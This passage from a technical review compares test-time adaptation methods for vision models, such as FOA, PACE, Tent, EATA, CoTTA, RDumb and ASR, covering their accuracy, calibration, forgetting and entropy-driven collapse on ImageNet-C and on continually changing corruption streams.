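| Zhang and colleagues, 50,000 images per corruption | 10 | 62.4% | – | ZOTTA 66.6% |
| Same test | 28 | 66.3% | – | ZOTTA 67.6% |
| Sójka and colleagues, continual, 50,000 images per corruption | 28 (PACE: 28 or 1) | 65.0% | 66.3% | PACE 67.0% |

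Each of the three new methods ranks first in its own paper, but none of the papers tests either of the other two. With 28 passes, the lead over the best older method is only 0.7 to 1.3 points. Stream length makes a larger difference. FOA and ZOA score about 4 points higher with 50,000 images per corruption than with 5,000, because forward-only optimisation needs many batches to make progress.

Sójka and colleagues also tested whether a better subspace would help PACE. They replaced the random matrix with the principal components of the gradients they had collected, which are the directions in which those gradients vary most. This version had an unfair advantage because its directions came from the test corruptions, but it scored only 64.8%, compared with 67.0% for the random subspace. A full random matrix also scored 67.0%, so the Fastfood shortcut did not lower the score.

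Their explanation is that principal components make the loss harder for CMA-ES to search. The loss changes sharply along some components and hardly at all along others, so no single step size suits them all. CMA-ES can adapt the shape of its sampling distribution to these differences, but this takes many rounds. On pixelated images, the ratio of the curvature along the steepest axis to that along the flattest was 710 with principal components and 1.61 with the Fastfood projection.

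This measurement is inconclusive because it covers only the coordinate axes. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the curvature is 50.5 along both, so their ratio is 1 instead of 100. The loss is still just as stretched, and just as hard to search with CMA-ES, which starts from a round distribution.

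## Accuracy and calibration on corruption benchmarks

In published comparisons, the ranking of the three kinds of method differs between models. Backpropagation is clearly ahead on a ResNet-50, but papers that propose forward-only methods report the opposite order on a ViT-Base. Most of this reversal comes from the loss functions and the choice of baselines.

### ResNet-50

Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods on a ResNet-50 at severity 5, each with its default settings. They reset the model before each corruption. The figures below are from their runs with no time limit. Each group column shows the average of their results for the corruptions in that group.

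| Method | Kind | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 3.1% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 18.9% | 18.2% |
| LAME | optimisation-free | 2.7% | 15.6% | 29.6% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| NEO | optimisation-free | 5.5% | 19.5% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | optimisation-free | 16.5% | 23.9% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 31.7% |
| SHOT-IM | backpropagation | 30.7% | 36.9% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 42.4% |
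| Tent | backpropagation | 31.0% | 36.2% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| SAR | backpropagation | 31.8% | 37.1% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 44.1% |
| ETA | backpropagation | 37.6% | 41.7% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 48.4% |
| DeYO | backpropagation | 37.9% | 42.1% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| CMF | backpropagation | 38.9% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 49.1% |

Every gradient-based method beats every optimisation-free one in all four groups. CMF gains 31.0 points over the unadapted model, 6.3 more than Tent. CMF (2024) leads ETA (2022) by less than a point, so progress on this test has been slow since 2022.

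Gradient steps help more on some corruptions than on others. On brightness changes, AdaBN reaches 65.3% and the best gradient-based method reaches 68.0%. On defocus blur, recomputing the batch-normalization statistics alone lowers accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%, while Tent, which also recomputes them but adds gradient steps, reaches 27.7%. NEO gains only 4.0 points on average, which is consistent with the earlier argument that correcting the final features cannot recover information lost in earlier layers.

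The table includes no forward-only methods. Niu and colleagues tested FOA on a ResNet-50 only under Gaussian noise, where its accuracy was 22.6%, well below Tent's 29.4%. Sreeram and colleagues measured 30.0% for Tent, so the two studies seem comparable. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, ZOTTA came closer to the accuracy of backpropagation methods but was still less accurate than SAR.

### ViT-Base

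Three studies report the same 55.5% accuracy for an unadapted ViT-Base, so they seem to use the same trained model. The first two columns below show results for the reset protocol, and the last column shows results for the continual protocol. Niu and colleagues do not mention resets, but Tent fails on fog and then recovers in their results, which implies that they reset the model between corruptions.

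| Method | Kind | Reset, Sreeram and colleagues | Reset, Niu and colleagues | Continual, Sójka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| LAME | optimisation-free | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| T3A | optimisation-free | – | 56.9% | 55.4% |
| Activation shifting | optimisation-free | – | 59.1% | – |
| NEO | optimisation-free | 59.2% | – | – |
| SHOT-IM | backpropagation | 52.8% | – | – |
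| Tent | backpropagation | 60.0% | 59.6% | 61.7% |
| CoTTA | backpropagation | – | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DeYO | backpropagation | 61.4% | – | – |
| SAR | backpropagation | 63.8% | 62.7% | 61.5% |
| ZeroSIAM | backpropagation | 67.8% | – | – |
| ETA | backpropagation | 68.4% | – | – |
| CMF | backpropagation | 69.0% | – | – |
| SPA | backpropagation | 70.1% | – | – |
| FOA | forward-only | – | 66.3% | 65.0% |
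| ZOA, 28 passes | forward-only | – | – | 66.3% |
| PACE | forward-only | – | – | 67.0% |

Forward-only optimisation does best in the last two columns, where FOA leads the best gradient-based baseline by 3.6 points with resets and PACE leads by 5.3 points without them. Sójka and colleagues found the same order on DeiT-B, a transformer with the same layout but trained differently, where Tent scored 55.5%, SAR 59.4%, FOA 61.3% and PACE 62.7%.

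But the only gradient-based baselines in these two papers are Tent, CoTTA and SAR, plus MEMO (57.2%) in the study by Niu and colleagues. The first column includes stronger ones. ETA, published two years before FOA, scores 2 points higher than FOA under the same protocol, and SPA scores almost 4 points higher. PACE is harder to compare because it ran without resets. FOA scored 1.3 points lower on a continual stream than with resets, and if the difference is similar for PACE, it would still score below CMF and SPA. So forward-only methods beat Tent, CoTTA and SAR on this model, but they do not beat backpropagation-based methods in general.

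Motion blur, zoom blur, frosted glass and elastic distortion, which smear or displace detail, account for about four-fifths of ETA's lead over FOA. FOA is slightly ahead on frost, fog, brightness and contrast, which change the overall look of the image. FOA's few prompt vectors and single shift of the final features may be enough to correct these global changes, while smeared detail may need corrections inside many layers.

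SPA's 70.1% matches the figure in its own paper, which makes it one of the better supported results in this field. ZeroSIAM ranks below ETA here, but it outperformed EATA, the full version of ETA, in the ZeroSIAM paper, which used weaker models.

The ResNet-50 and the ViT-Base also appear to differ in training data. The name of the weights file that Niu and colleagues link to indicates that the ViT was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes. This may explain some of the ViT's higher starting accuracy, and perhaps some of the difference in how methods rank on the two models.

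### Loss, parameters or optimiser?

FOA differs from Tent in three ways. It changes a prompt instead of the normalisation parameters, it uses CMA-ES instead of gradient descent, and its loss adds a penalty for departing from source statistics. Niu and colleagues tested all eight combinations on the ViT-Base, without activation shifting:

| Parameters | Optimiser | Entropy only | FOA's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
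| Normalisation layers | gradient descent | 59.6% (Tent) | 70.5% |
| Normalisation layers | CMA-ES | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three prompt vectors | gradient descent | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Three prompt vectors | CMA-ES | 44.9% | 65.4% (FOA) |

The loss makes the largest difference to accuracy. With gradient descent, replacing entropy with FOA's loss raises accuracy by 10.9 points when adapting the normalisation layers and by 13.9 when adapting a prompt. With CMA-ES and a prompt, the gain is 20.5 points. Adapting a prompt instead of the normalisation parameters lowers accuracy by 8.9 points under entropy and 5.9 under FOA's loss. FOA therefore beats Tent because of its loss, even though it adapts a prompt.

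The comparison also shows that the advantage of backpropagation is that it can handle many parameters at once. CMA-ES does about as well as the exact gradient on a prompt of 2,304 numbers when both use FOA's loss, but it fails completely on the normalisation layers, where the gradient reaches 70.5%. PACE recovers part of backpropagation's advantage by searching a random subspace of the normalisation parameters.

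The 10.9 points probably overstate how much the loss helps on a typical corruption, because Tent's average includes 2.3% on fog. If the new loss raises fog to about 75%, which is what SPA achieves, that one corruption supplies almost 5 of the 10.9 points. But the loss also helps where fog plays no part. Niu and colleagues repeated part of the test under Gaussian noise on the ResNet-50 and on VisionMamba, an image model that processes patches as a sequence without a transformer's attention layers:

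| Gaussian noise | ResNet-50 accuracy | VisionMamba accuracy | ResNet-50 calibration error (ECE) | VisionMamba calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 3.0% | 40.9% | 19.7% | 3.8% |
| Recomputed statistics | 16.0% | – | 1.3% | – |
| FOA | 22.6% | 49.6% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Tent | 29.4% | 49.2% | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| SAR | 30.7% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| FOA's loss, gradient descent on normalisation layers | 33.6% | 56.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

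Updating the normalisation layers by gradient descent on FOA's loss outperforms doing so on Tent's loss by 4.2 points on ResNet-50 and 7.3 on VisionMamba. It also outperforms the full FOA method by 11.0 points on ResNet-50 and 6.9 on VisionMamba.

The comparison of optimisers is less controlled. For CMA-ES, Niu and colleagues add up the entropy of 64 images and multiply the statistics term by 0.4. For gradient descent, they average the entropy and multiply the statistics term by 30. As written, these formulas give the statistics term 4,800 times more weight relative to entropy under gradient descent. Niu and colleagues chose both settings to give the two terms a similar size, so their code may scale the terms differently from the formulas. FOA also has an advantage over ordinary gradient descent because it outputs the best of 28 predictions for each batch.

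Later studies support the conclusion about the loss. Adding a source statistics term improved FOZO by 2.8 points and ZOTTA by 6.0, and MGTTA's loss beat Tent's on three other datasets with an ordinary optimiser. ETA, CMF and SPA also correct the weakness of plain entropy, but without source statistics. They reach 68.4% to 70.1% by filtering images or by replacing entropy with a different target.

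### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number of predictions, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Take 100 predictions, of which 60 have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 10%. Overall confidence (74%) and accuracy (72%) are almost equal, but the ECE counts errors in both directions without letting them cancel.

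Niu and colleagues measured these values for the ViT-Base:

| Method | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE | ImageNet-R ECE | ImageNet-Sketch ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| LAME | 54.1% | 11.0% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| T3A | 56.9% | 26.8% | 25.9% | 37.4% |
| Activation shifting | 59.1% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Tent | 59.6% | 18.5% | 7.2% | 22.8% |
| CoTTA | 61.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 17.9% |
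| SAR | 62.7% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| FOA | 66.3% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 7.8% |

Whether a method uses backpropagation does not predict its calibration. T3A, which does no optimisation, is the worst calibrated method on all three datasets. CoTTA and SAR, which use backpropagation, reduce the unadapted model's calibration error on ImageNet-C but more than double it on drawings. FOA has the lowest calibration error on ImageNet-C and barely changes the error on the other two datasets.

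Tent's poor calibration follows from its loss, which rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Its average ECE includes the failure on fog, where the ECE was 93.5%, but over the other fourteen corruptions it still averages 13.2%, compared with 7.8% for the unadapted model. With only two candidates per batch, FOA matches Tent's accuracy of 59.6% and has an ECE of 9.7%.

T3A probably has a different problem. It replaces the classifier's trained weights with averages of feature vectors, which can change the scale of the class scores. A larger scale raises confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. The results on individual corruptions fit this explanation. T3A reduces the ECE on fog from 49.2% to 14.7% and on low contrast from 19.3% to 6.1%, but raises it on most other corruptions, often from about 6% to about 30%.

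This makes sense if the unadapted model is underconfident on fog, because raising confidence where it is too low improves calibration. The model's accuracy on fog is 65.7%, so if it were completely certain of every prediction, its ECE would be 34.3%. Overconfidence alone cannot produce a larger value, so the measured 49.2% must include a good deal of underconfidence.

Niu and colleagues attribute FOA's low expected calibration error (ECE) mainly to the statistics term, but their ablation shows a larger role for entropy. The ECE was 10.5% without adaptation, 36.8% with entropy alone, 9.4% with the statistics term alone and 3.3% with both. The statistics term alone therefore barely improves calibration. A likely explanation is that it leaves some predictions underconfident, and a moderate amount of entropy minimisation corrects this.

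The effect of λ, the weight of the statistics term, fits this account. Under Gaussian noise, the ECE was 5.9% at λ = 0.1, fell to 2.5% at the default of 0.4, and rose to 4.4% at λ = 1, while accuracy varied by no more than 0.7 points. Calibration is therefore more sensitive than accuracy to the balance between the two terms, and a balance that suits one model may not suit another. In the Gaussian noise tests, gradient descent with FOA's loss had an ECE of 12.8% on the ResNet-50 and 13.6% on VisionMamba, slightly worse than Tent.

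A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. When CMA-ES was used to adapt the ViT-Base's normalisation layers with FOA's loss, ECE fell to 5.8%, but accuracy was only 0.1%. The ECE was low because the model's confidence was low too. Recomputing statistics on the ResNet-50 gave a less extreme result, with an ECE of 1.3% and an accuracy of 16.0%. The confidence scores of such a model have some value, since users can see from them that its answers are unreliable, but they do not make the answers more accurate.

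### Does the order hold on other shifts?

The advantage of forward-only methods over Tent mostly disappears on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. The table also covers ImageNet-Sketch, DomainNet-126 and ImageNetV2, which contains newly collected ordinary photographs. For DomainNet-126, Sójka and colleagues tested models trained on photographs using clip art, paintings and sketches. Both figures for PACE also come from them, while the other results for ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch come from Niu and colleagues.

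| ViT-Base accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 59.5% | 75.4% | 44.9% | 53.1% |
| T3A | 58.0% | 75.5% | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| Tent | 63.9% | 75.2% | 49.1% | 53.8% |
| SAR | 63.3% | 75.1% | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| CoTTA | 63.5% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 62.0% |
| FOA | 63.8% | 75.4% | 49.9% | 56.0% |
| PACE | 64.5% | – | – | 57.0% |

On ImageNet-R, FOA and Tent are level, and PACE leads Tent by 0.6 points, compared with 5.3 on ImageNet-C. Newer gradient-based methods are well ahead, with 68.2% for SPA and 70.2% for MGTTA in their own papers. PACE has a larger lead over Tent on DeiT-B, where it scored 59.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.4% for SAR and 56.1% for Tent.

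The methods rank differently again on DomainNet-126. CoTTA, which came last among the three gradient-based baselines in the continual test on ImageNet-C, leads by 5 points, and T3A does slightly better than FOA. CoTTA's lead also depends on the model. On DeiT-B it scored 60.4%, barely above the 60.2% without adaptation, while PACE reached 64.3%. On ImageNetV2, no method changes accuracy by more than 0.3 points. Its photographs have no shared distortion like noise or fog, so these methods have little to correct.

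FOA may gain less on ImageNet-R partly because its source statistics describe images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while ImageNet-R contains only 200 of them. Even perfectly restored features would have a somewhat different mean and spread, so the loss pulls them towards a slightly wrong target. Niu and colleagues halved λ for this dataset, which weakens the pull, though their stated reason was to balance the two loss terms. The mismatch in classes cannot be the full explanation, because MGTTA also uses source statistics in its loss and still beat Tent on ImageNet-R by 3.3 points.

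### Tuning without labels

Researchers have labels that a deployed system lacks, and the studies above differ in how they handle this when choosing a learning rate or a threshold. Niu and colleagues chose one setting each for LAME and T3A based on accuracy on ImageNet-C, which gave both methods help that no real user could get. Both still scored worse than FOA. They kept three prompt vectors for FOA, although five or seven worked slightly better, because test data is normally unavailable for tuning.

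Sójka and colleagues used published settings where they existed and otherwise tuned the learning rate for the experiment. These settings may explain why Tent scored higher in their continual test, without resets, than in the other two studies, which used resets. Tent cannot have failed on fog in the same way in the continual test, because the damage would have carried over to the five corruptions that follow.

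Sreeram and colleagues used default settings throughout, which is closer to real use but penalises methods whose defaults were designed for other models. SHOT-IM, which updates the whole feature extractor, more than doubled the ResNet-50's accuracy but made the ViT-Base worse, with an accuracy of only 1.6% on low-contrast images. A user without labels might not notice such a decline until the predictions became obviously wrong.

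Such choices can matter more than the differences between methods. For DeYO on the ViT-Base, three papers report accuracies of 61.4%, 66.0% and 68.2%. The lowest figure is low mostly because DeYO scored 1.8% on fog, and without fog the average is 65.6%. Failure on one of the fifteen corruptions can lower the average by more than 4 points, so a method's rank may depend on whether the learning rate used caused such a failure.

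The random choice of test images matters less. Even if we treat the fifteen corrupted versions of each photograph as a single observation, 50,000 photographs give a standard error of about 0.2 points. Repeated runs can also differ because of the image order and the random numbers used in the search. Sreeram and colleagues used one random seed, though they agree with an earlier study that the seed makes a negligible difference. Gaps of less than a point between papers are weak evidence that one method is better, mainly because the papers use different settings.

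### Overfitting to ImageNet-C

Researchers have tested designs on the same fifteen corruptions for years and kept the ones that worked. PACE's default search dimension and detection threshold, for example, are the values that scored best on ImageNet-C. This kind of selection can inflate a method's score even if the method never sees a label during the test.

Results on other datasets offer a rough check for overfitting to ImageNet-C. From ImageNet-C to ImageNet-R, FOA's gain over the unadapted model falls from 10.8 to 4.3 points, and ZOA's with 28 passes falls from 10.8 to 3.1. Tent's gain stays about the same (4.1 and 4.4 points in the study by Niu and colleagues). Overfitting could explain this pattern, but so could source statistics that suit corruptions better than artistic renditions. The two explanations are hard to separate without new corruptions that played no part in the design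 of these methods.

There is some evidence against severe overfitting. Sójka and colleagues kept PACE's settings unchanged across two models and three benchmarks, except for a smaller λ on ImageNet-R. In all six tests, PACE improved on the unadapted model and beat FOA by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

### Source statistics from the test photographs

FOA, ZOA and PACE use source statistics computed on the clean ImageNet validation set, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the same images. These methods therefore adapt toward the average features of the clean versions of their test images. They receive no labels and no pairing between clean and corrupted copies, but their target statistics come from exactly the same mix of classes and scenes as the test set, which a real deployment could not guarantee.

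Overlap between the clean source images and the corrupted test images probably has little practical effect. In tests with Gaussian noise, Niu and colleagues varied the number of source images and found that accuracy and ECE were stable from about 32 images upwards. With 32 source images out of 50,000, only about one in 25 test batches of 64 would contain a corrupted copy of a source image, so memory of particular images can hardly explain the gains.

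A simple calculation also shows why so few source images can be enough. The mean of n independent values misses the true mean by about σ/√n, where σ is their standard deviation. This error is about 0.18σ for 32 source images and 0.125σ for a test batch of 64. Using thousands of source images nearly removes the first error but not the second, so the comparison between batch and source is still noisy.

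The test does not show whether the source images can come from outside the validation set. A small sample from that set shares its camera styles, cropping and class balance. A hospital or factory that collects 32 clean images in one afternoon may get a much less representative sample. FOA also improved accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and 5.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which is more reassuring because those datasets are not made from the validation photographs.

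Source statistics also affect the fairness of the comparison with Tent and SAR, which receive no information about clean images beyond the trained weights. With the same statistics, gradient descent reached 70.5% in the factor test, 4 points above the full FOA. Backpropagation is therefore more accurate on the ViT-Base, as well as on the ResNet-50, when both methods have the same information.

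## Forgetting the source domain and collapse on long streams

A model that has adapted to fog may do worse once the fog lifts, because it processes the clear images with the same γ and β that it adapted to fog. Researchers measure this forgetting by testing the adapted model on clean source images. In collapse, the model assigns nearly all incoming images to one or a few classes. A model can forget a little without collapsing, but a collapsed model usually fails on clean images too.

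### Clean accuracy after adaptation

In the FOA paper, Niu and colleagues tested a ViT-Base on the clean ImageNet validation set:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Change | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 85.17% | – | 9.6% |
| FOA | 85.11% | −0.06 | 2.1% |
| Tent | 84.80% | −0.37 | 3.9% |
| SAR | 84.52% | −0.65 | 0.9% |
| CoTTA | 83.91% | −1.26 | 1.8% |

The order fits the usual claim, since FOA does not update the weights and loses least. But all the losses are small, and every method improved the model's calibration on clean images. The test may also be mild, because Niu and colleagues do not say whether the models had already adapted to corrupted images. If they had not, the figures only measure the loss from adapting on a stream that does not need it.

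Methods without backpropagation can also lose accuracy on the source domain. When Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the batch statistics, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell by 2 points, more than any loss in the table, though restoring the stored statistics reverses the drop immediately.

In the EATA paper, Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to corrupted images at severity 5 and then tested it on clean ones. Even when they restored the source model before each new corruption, Tent's clean accuracy was consistently below the source model's. Without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly after the first three corruption types (about 2,350 batches), eventually reaching 0%. Tent lost more clean accuracy when the corruption was more severe and after more adaptation steps.

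These measurements may understate how much a model forgets. Each method kept adapting while it processed the clean images, so it could recover during the test. Accuracy on the first clean images after a long run of noisy ones might be lower than the average.

### EATA: protecting the weights that matter

EATA adds a penalty to ETA's filtered entropy loss. The penalty grows as the affine parameters θ move away from their source values θ°:

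L = S(x)·H(x) + β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

S(x) is ETA's weight for an image, which is zero if the filter rejects it, and H(x) is the prediction entropy. The importance ωᵢ determines how strongly the penalty holds each parameter in place. EATA computes it once, before adaptation starts:

1. It collects Q unlabelled images that resemble the source data, 2,000 in the main experiments.
2. The source model predicts a class for each image, and EATA treats this prediction as the true label.
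3. A backward pass computes the gradient of the ordinary classification loss for each image.
4. EATA squares the gradient for each parameter and averages the squares over the images.

The result is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. Changing a parameter that has a small gradient on clean images has little effect on the predictions for those images, so the penalty restricts it only weakly.

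A short calculation shows how the penalty works. If the entropy loss pushes a parameter with a constant gradient g, the parameter stops moving when the two forces balance:

g + 2βωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°) = 0, so θᵢ − θᵢ° = −g / (2βωᵢ)

Under the same gradient g, a parameter with 100 times the importance moves a hundredth as far. Without the penalty, both would keep moving. In a real stream g keeps changing, but the penalty still pulls a parameter back harder the further it has moved.

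The penalty reduces accuracy on corrupted images only slightly. With resets, ETA averaged 48.1% over the fifteen corruptions and EATA averaged 47.8%. Without resets, EATA averaged 48.0%, and its clean accuracy stayed very close to the original throughout the run. About 300 source-like images were enough for stable results, but a deployed system has to obtain them. Niu and colleagues suggest picking them out of the test stream with a detector for unusual images, which adds another component that can fail.

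### CoTTA: a slow teacher and random restoration

CoTTA, by Wang, Fink and colleagues, keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher predicts the class probabilities for each image, and averages its predictions over many altered copies when confidence is low. The student then takes a gradient step towards the teacher's prediction. Finally, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

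θ(teacher) ← 0.999·θ(teacher) + 0.001·θ(student)

After one bad student update, the teacher therefore moves only a thousandth of the way toward the student. This slows the feedback in which a model trains on its own mistakes, but a long run of similar mistakes still shifts the teacher. At this rate, the teacher covers half the distance to an unchanging student in about 690 batches.

The second safeguard is random restoration, in which CoTTA resets a small random share of the weights to their source values after each step. In the FOA paper's comparison, each weight had a 1% chance of restoration per step, so only about 0.04% of weights would never be restored during the 782 batches of one corruption. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes a rate of 0.1%, at which 46% would never be restored.

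CoTTA updates all the network's weights, while Tent and EATA update only the affine parameters. CoTTA also restores weights at random, regardless of how much they matter for clean images. These two factors may explain why CoTTA lost the most clean accuracy in the FOA test, although it was designed to prevent forgetting.

### How minimising entropy leads to collapse

Tent's loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, so a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty minimizes it. Gradient descent can reach this state only if there is a path along which entropy keeps falling, and whether such a path exists depends on how confident the model is at the start.

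Take two images, one of class A and one of class B, and suppose the model assigns each to its correct class with the same confidence. Now let a change in shared parameters add the same amount to the score of class A for both images. Their average entropy changes as follows:

| Added to the score of class A | Initial confidence 0.7 | Initial confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
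| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether the initial confidence is 0.95 or 0.7, a shift of 10 assigns both images to class A with near certainty and removes almost all the entropy. At 0.95, entropy rises before it falls as the shift grows, so small steps that reduce entropy lead back to the correct answers. At 0.7, entropy falls from the start, which makes the balanced state unstable, and a slight excess of class A in one batch is enough to start the collapse. The threshold between these two behaviors is a confidence of about 0.82, where the entropy gradient of a two-class prediction is largest.

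A real network has many more parameters and classes, but the example suggests that collapse should be more likely under severe corruption, where the model is less confident. An experiment in the EATA paper fits this. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise with ten times its usual learning rate. At severity 3, accuracy hardly changed (54.7% to 54.9%). At severity 5, it fell from 28.4% to 12.9%, which is worse than recomputing the statistics without any learning.

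In the FOA paper, Tent scored only 2.3% on fog, compared with 65.7% for the unadapted ViT-Base. Tent's calibration error of 93.5% means that its average confidence was above 90% while it got nearly every image wrong. If we assume that accuracy stayed at 65.7% and then suddenly dropped to 0.1%, the accuracy of giving the same answer for every image, the collapse came after only about 26 of the 782 batches.

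On brightness, the next corruption in the table, Tent was back up to 79.1%, evidently because it had been reset. CoTTA showed a similar drop and recovery in the same table. It scored 9.7% on low contrast, where the unadapted model scored 32.6%, and then 64.5% on elastic distortion.

### CCC: streams that keep changing

The usual continual test joins the fifteen corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5 into one stream. Press and colleagues found it too short to show whether some methods eventually fail. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy can mean either that the model is deteriorating or that the images have become harder. And the stream switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, whereas dust on a lens builds up gradually.

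Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and fades one out as the other fades in. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues first measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every pair of corruptions and severities, more than 463 million corrupted images in all. A stream then works like this:

1. It starts with one corruption, such as noise, at the severity that gives the desired accuracy.
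2. At each step, it either lowers the severity of that corruption by 0.25 or raises the severity of the next one by 0.25, whichever keeps the unadapted model's accuracy closest to the target.
3. It draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 validation images for that step, depending on the chosen speed, and crops and flips them at random before corrupting them.
4. Once the first corruption has disappeared, the second starts to give way to a third.

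The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each level has nine streams, one for each combination of three speeds and three corruption orders. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the joined ImageNet-C stream with 50,000 images per corruption.

| ResNet-50 accuracy | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
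| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. This is looser than defining collapse as predicting only a few classes. CoTTA meets their definition with 14.9% accuracy on CCC-Easy, but it must still be predicting many classes, because always predicting the same class would score 0.1%.

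On the joined ImageNet-C stream, ETA beats EATA and shows no sign of collapse, but on CCC-Medium it ends up far below the unadapted model. Its filters remove uncertain and redundant images, but they do not limit how far the parameters can move in total. EATA differs from ETA only in its penalty, so the penalty must account for the 34-point gap between them on CCC-Medium.

Even with the penalty, EATA can do worse than the unadapted model. Press and colleagues tested it with nine networks on CCC-Medium, and for one of them, a ViT-Base, accuracy was 38.5% with EATA and 42.0% without adaptation. On the shorter joined stream, EATA had raised the ViT's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%.

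EATA's results also vary between experiments. The EATA paper reports an average of 48.0% for the joined ImageNet-C stream without resets, 6 points more than Press and colleagues measured on the same architecture. They averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, which may explain part of the gap.

### RDumb: resetting on a timer

RDumb runs ETA but restores the source weights every 1,000 batches, regardless of the model's state. With 64 images per batch, this happens every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC stream. Press and colleagues chose the interval using ImageNet-C corruptions that are not among the fifteen in the test.

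This simple rule matched or beat every other method tested. RDumb led EATA by 4.7 points on the joined stream and 3.5 on CCC-Medium, but by only 0.9 on CCC-Hard, which is less than the variation between runs. On the ViT-Base, where EATA failed, RDumb reached 50.2%. EATA was ahead on two of the nine networks, by at most 0.4 points.

RDumb works because entropy minimisation tends to help early and do harm later. ETA gains most of its accuracy within the first few hundred batches, while collapse on these streams usually takes longer. A reset discards the useful changes along with the harmful ones, but the method can quickly relearn the useful ones. RDumb would fail if the model collapsed well before the first reset. The ViT-Base in the fog example appears to have collapsed well before its thousandth batch, so resetting every thousand batches would have been too late.

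### Choosing when and what to reset

Three papers from 2026 try to replace the timer with a warning signal.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tracks the entropy of the model's predictions and resets the model when the entropy differs from its running average by more than 2.5 standard deviations. On CCC-Medium streams of one million images, this raised average accuracy to 44.2%, from 41.6% with RDumb. The gain was 5.7 points on the fastest-changing streams and 0.5 on the slowest. A partial reset, which moves the weights only partway back to the source model, gave no clear benefit (41.7%).

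This is weak evidence that timing matters. If the entropy were normally distributed around its average, about one step in 80 would exceed the threshold by chance, which would trigger resets far more often than RDumb's timer. The improvement might therefore come from more frequent resets rather than better-timed ones. Mishra does not report the number of resets or compare against RDumb with shorter intervals. The single-author preprint also gives the gains as 2 to 3 points in one place and 3 to 5 in another.

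Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use a signal closer to the definition of collapse. Their method, ASR, averages the raw class scores over a batch, turns the averages into probabilities p̂, and computes

C = Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ

C is the negative entropy of the average prediction, so it rises as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from about −6.9, when the average prediction is spread evenly, to 0, when a single class has all the probability. ASR resets when C exceeds its running average. In a test of ETA on CCC-Hard, the correlation between C and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

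ASR also resets only part of the network. Earlier research on noisy labels had found that the damage starts in the layers nearest the output, so ASR restores these first. The share of layers it restores is

r = r₀ + λ·(C − C̄)

where C̄ is the running average and r₀ a fixed minimum. The further C rises above its average, the more layers return to the source. If r is 0.5 in a network with 15 adaptable layers, ASR restores the last eight and keeps what the first seven have learned.

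A Fisher penalty then helps recover useful knowledge that the reset removed. ASR's penalty pulls the parameters towards an average of their earlier adapted values, rather than towards the source model as EATA's does. The strength of ASR's penalty is proportional to the square of the share of images on which the current model and the source model disagree, so it is 16 times as strong at 80% disagreement as at 20%.

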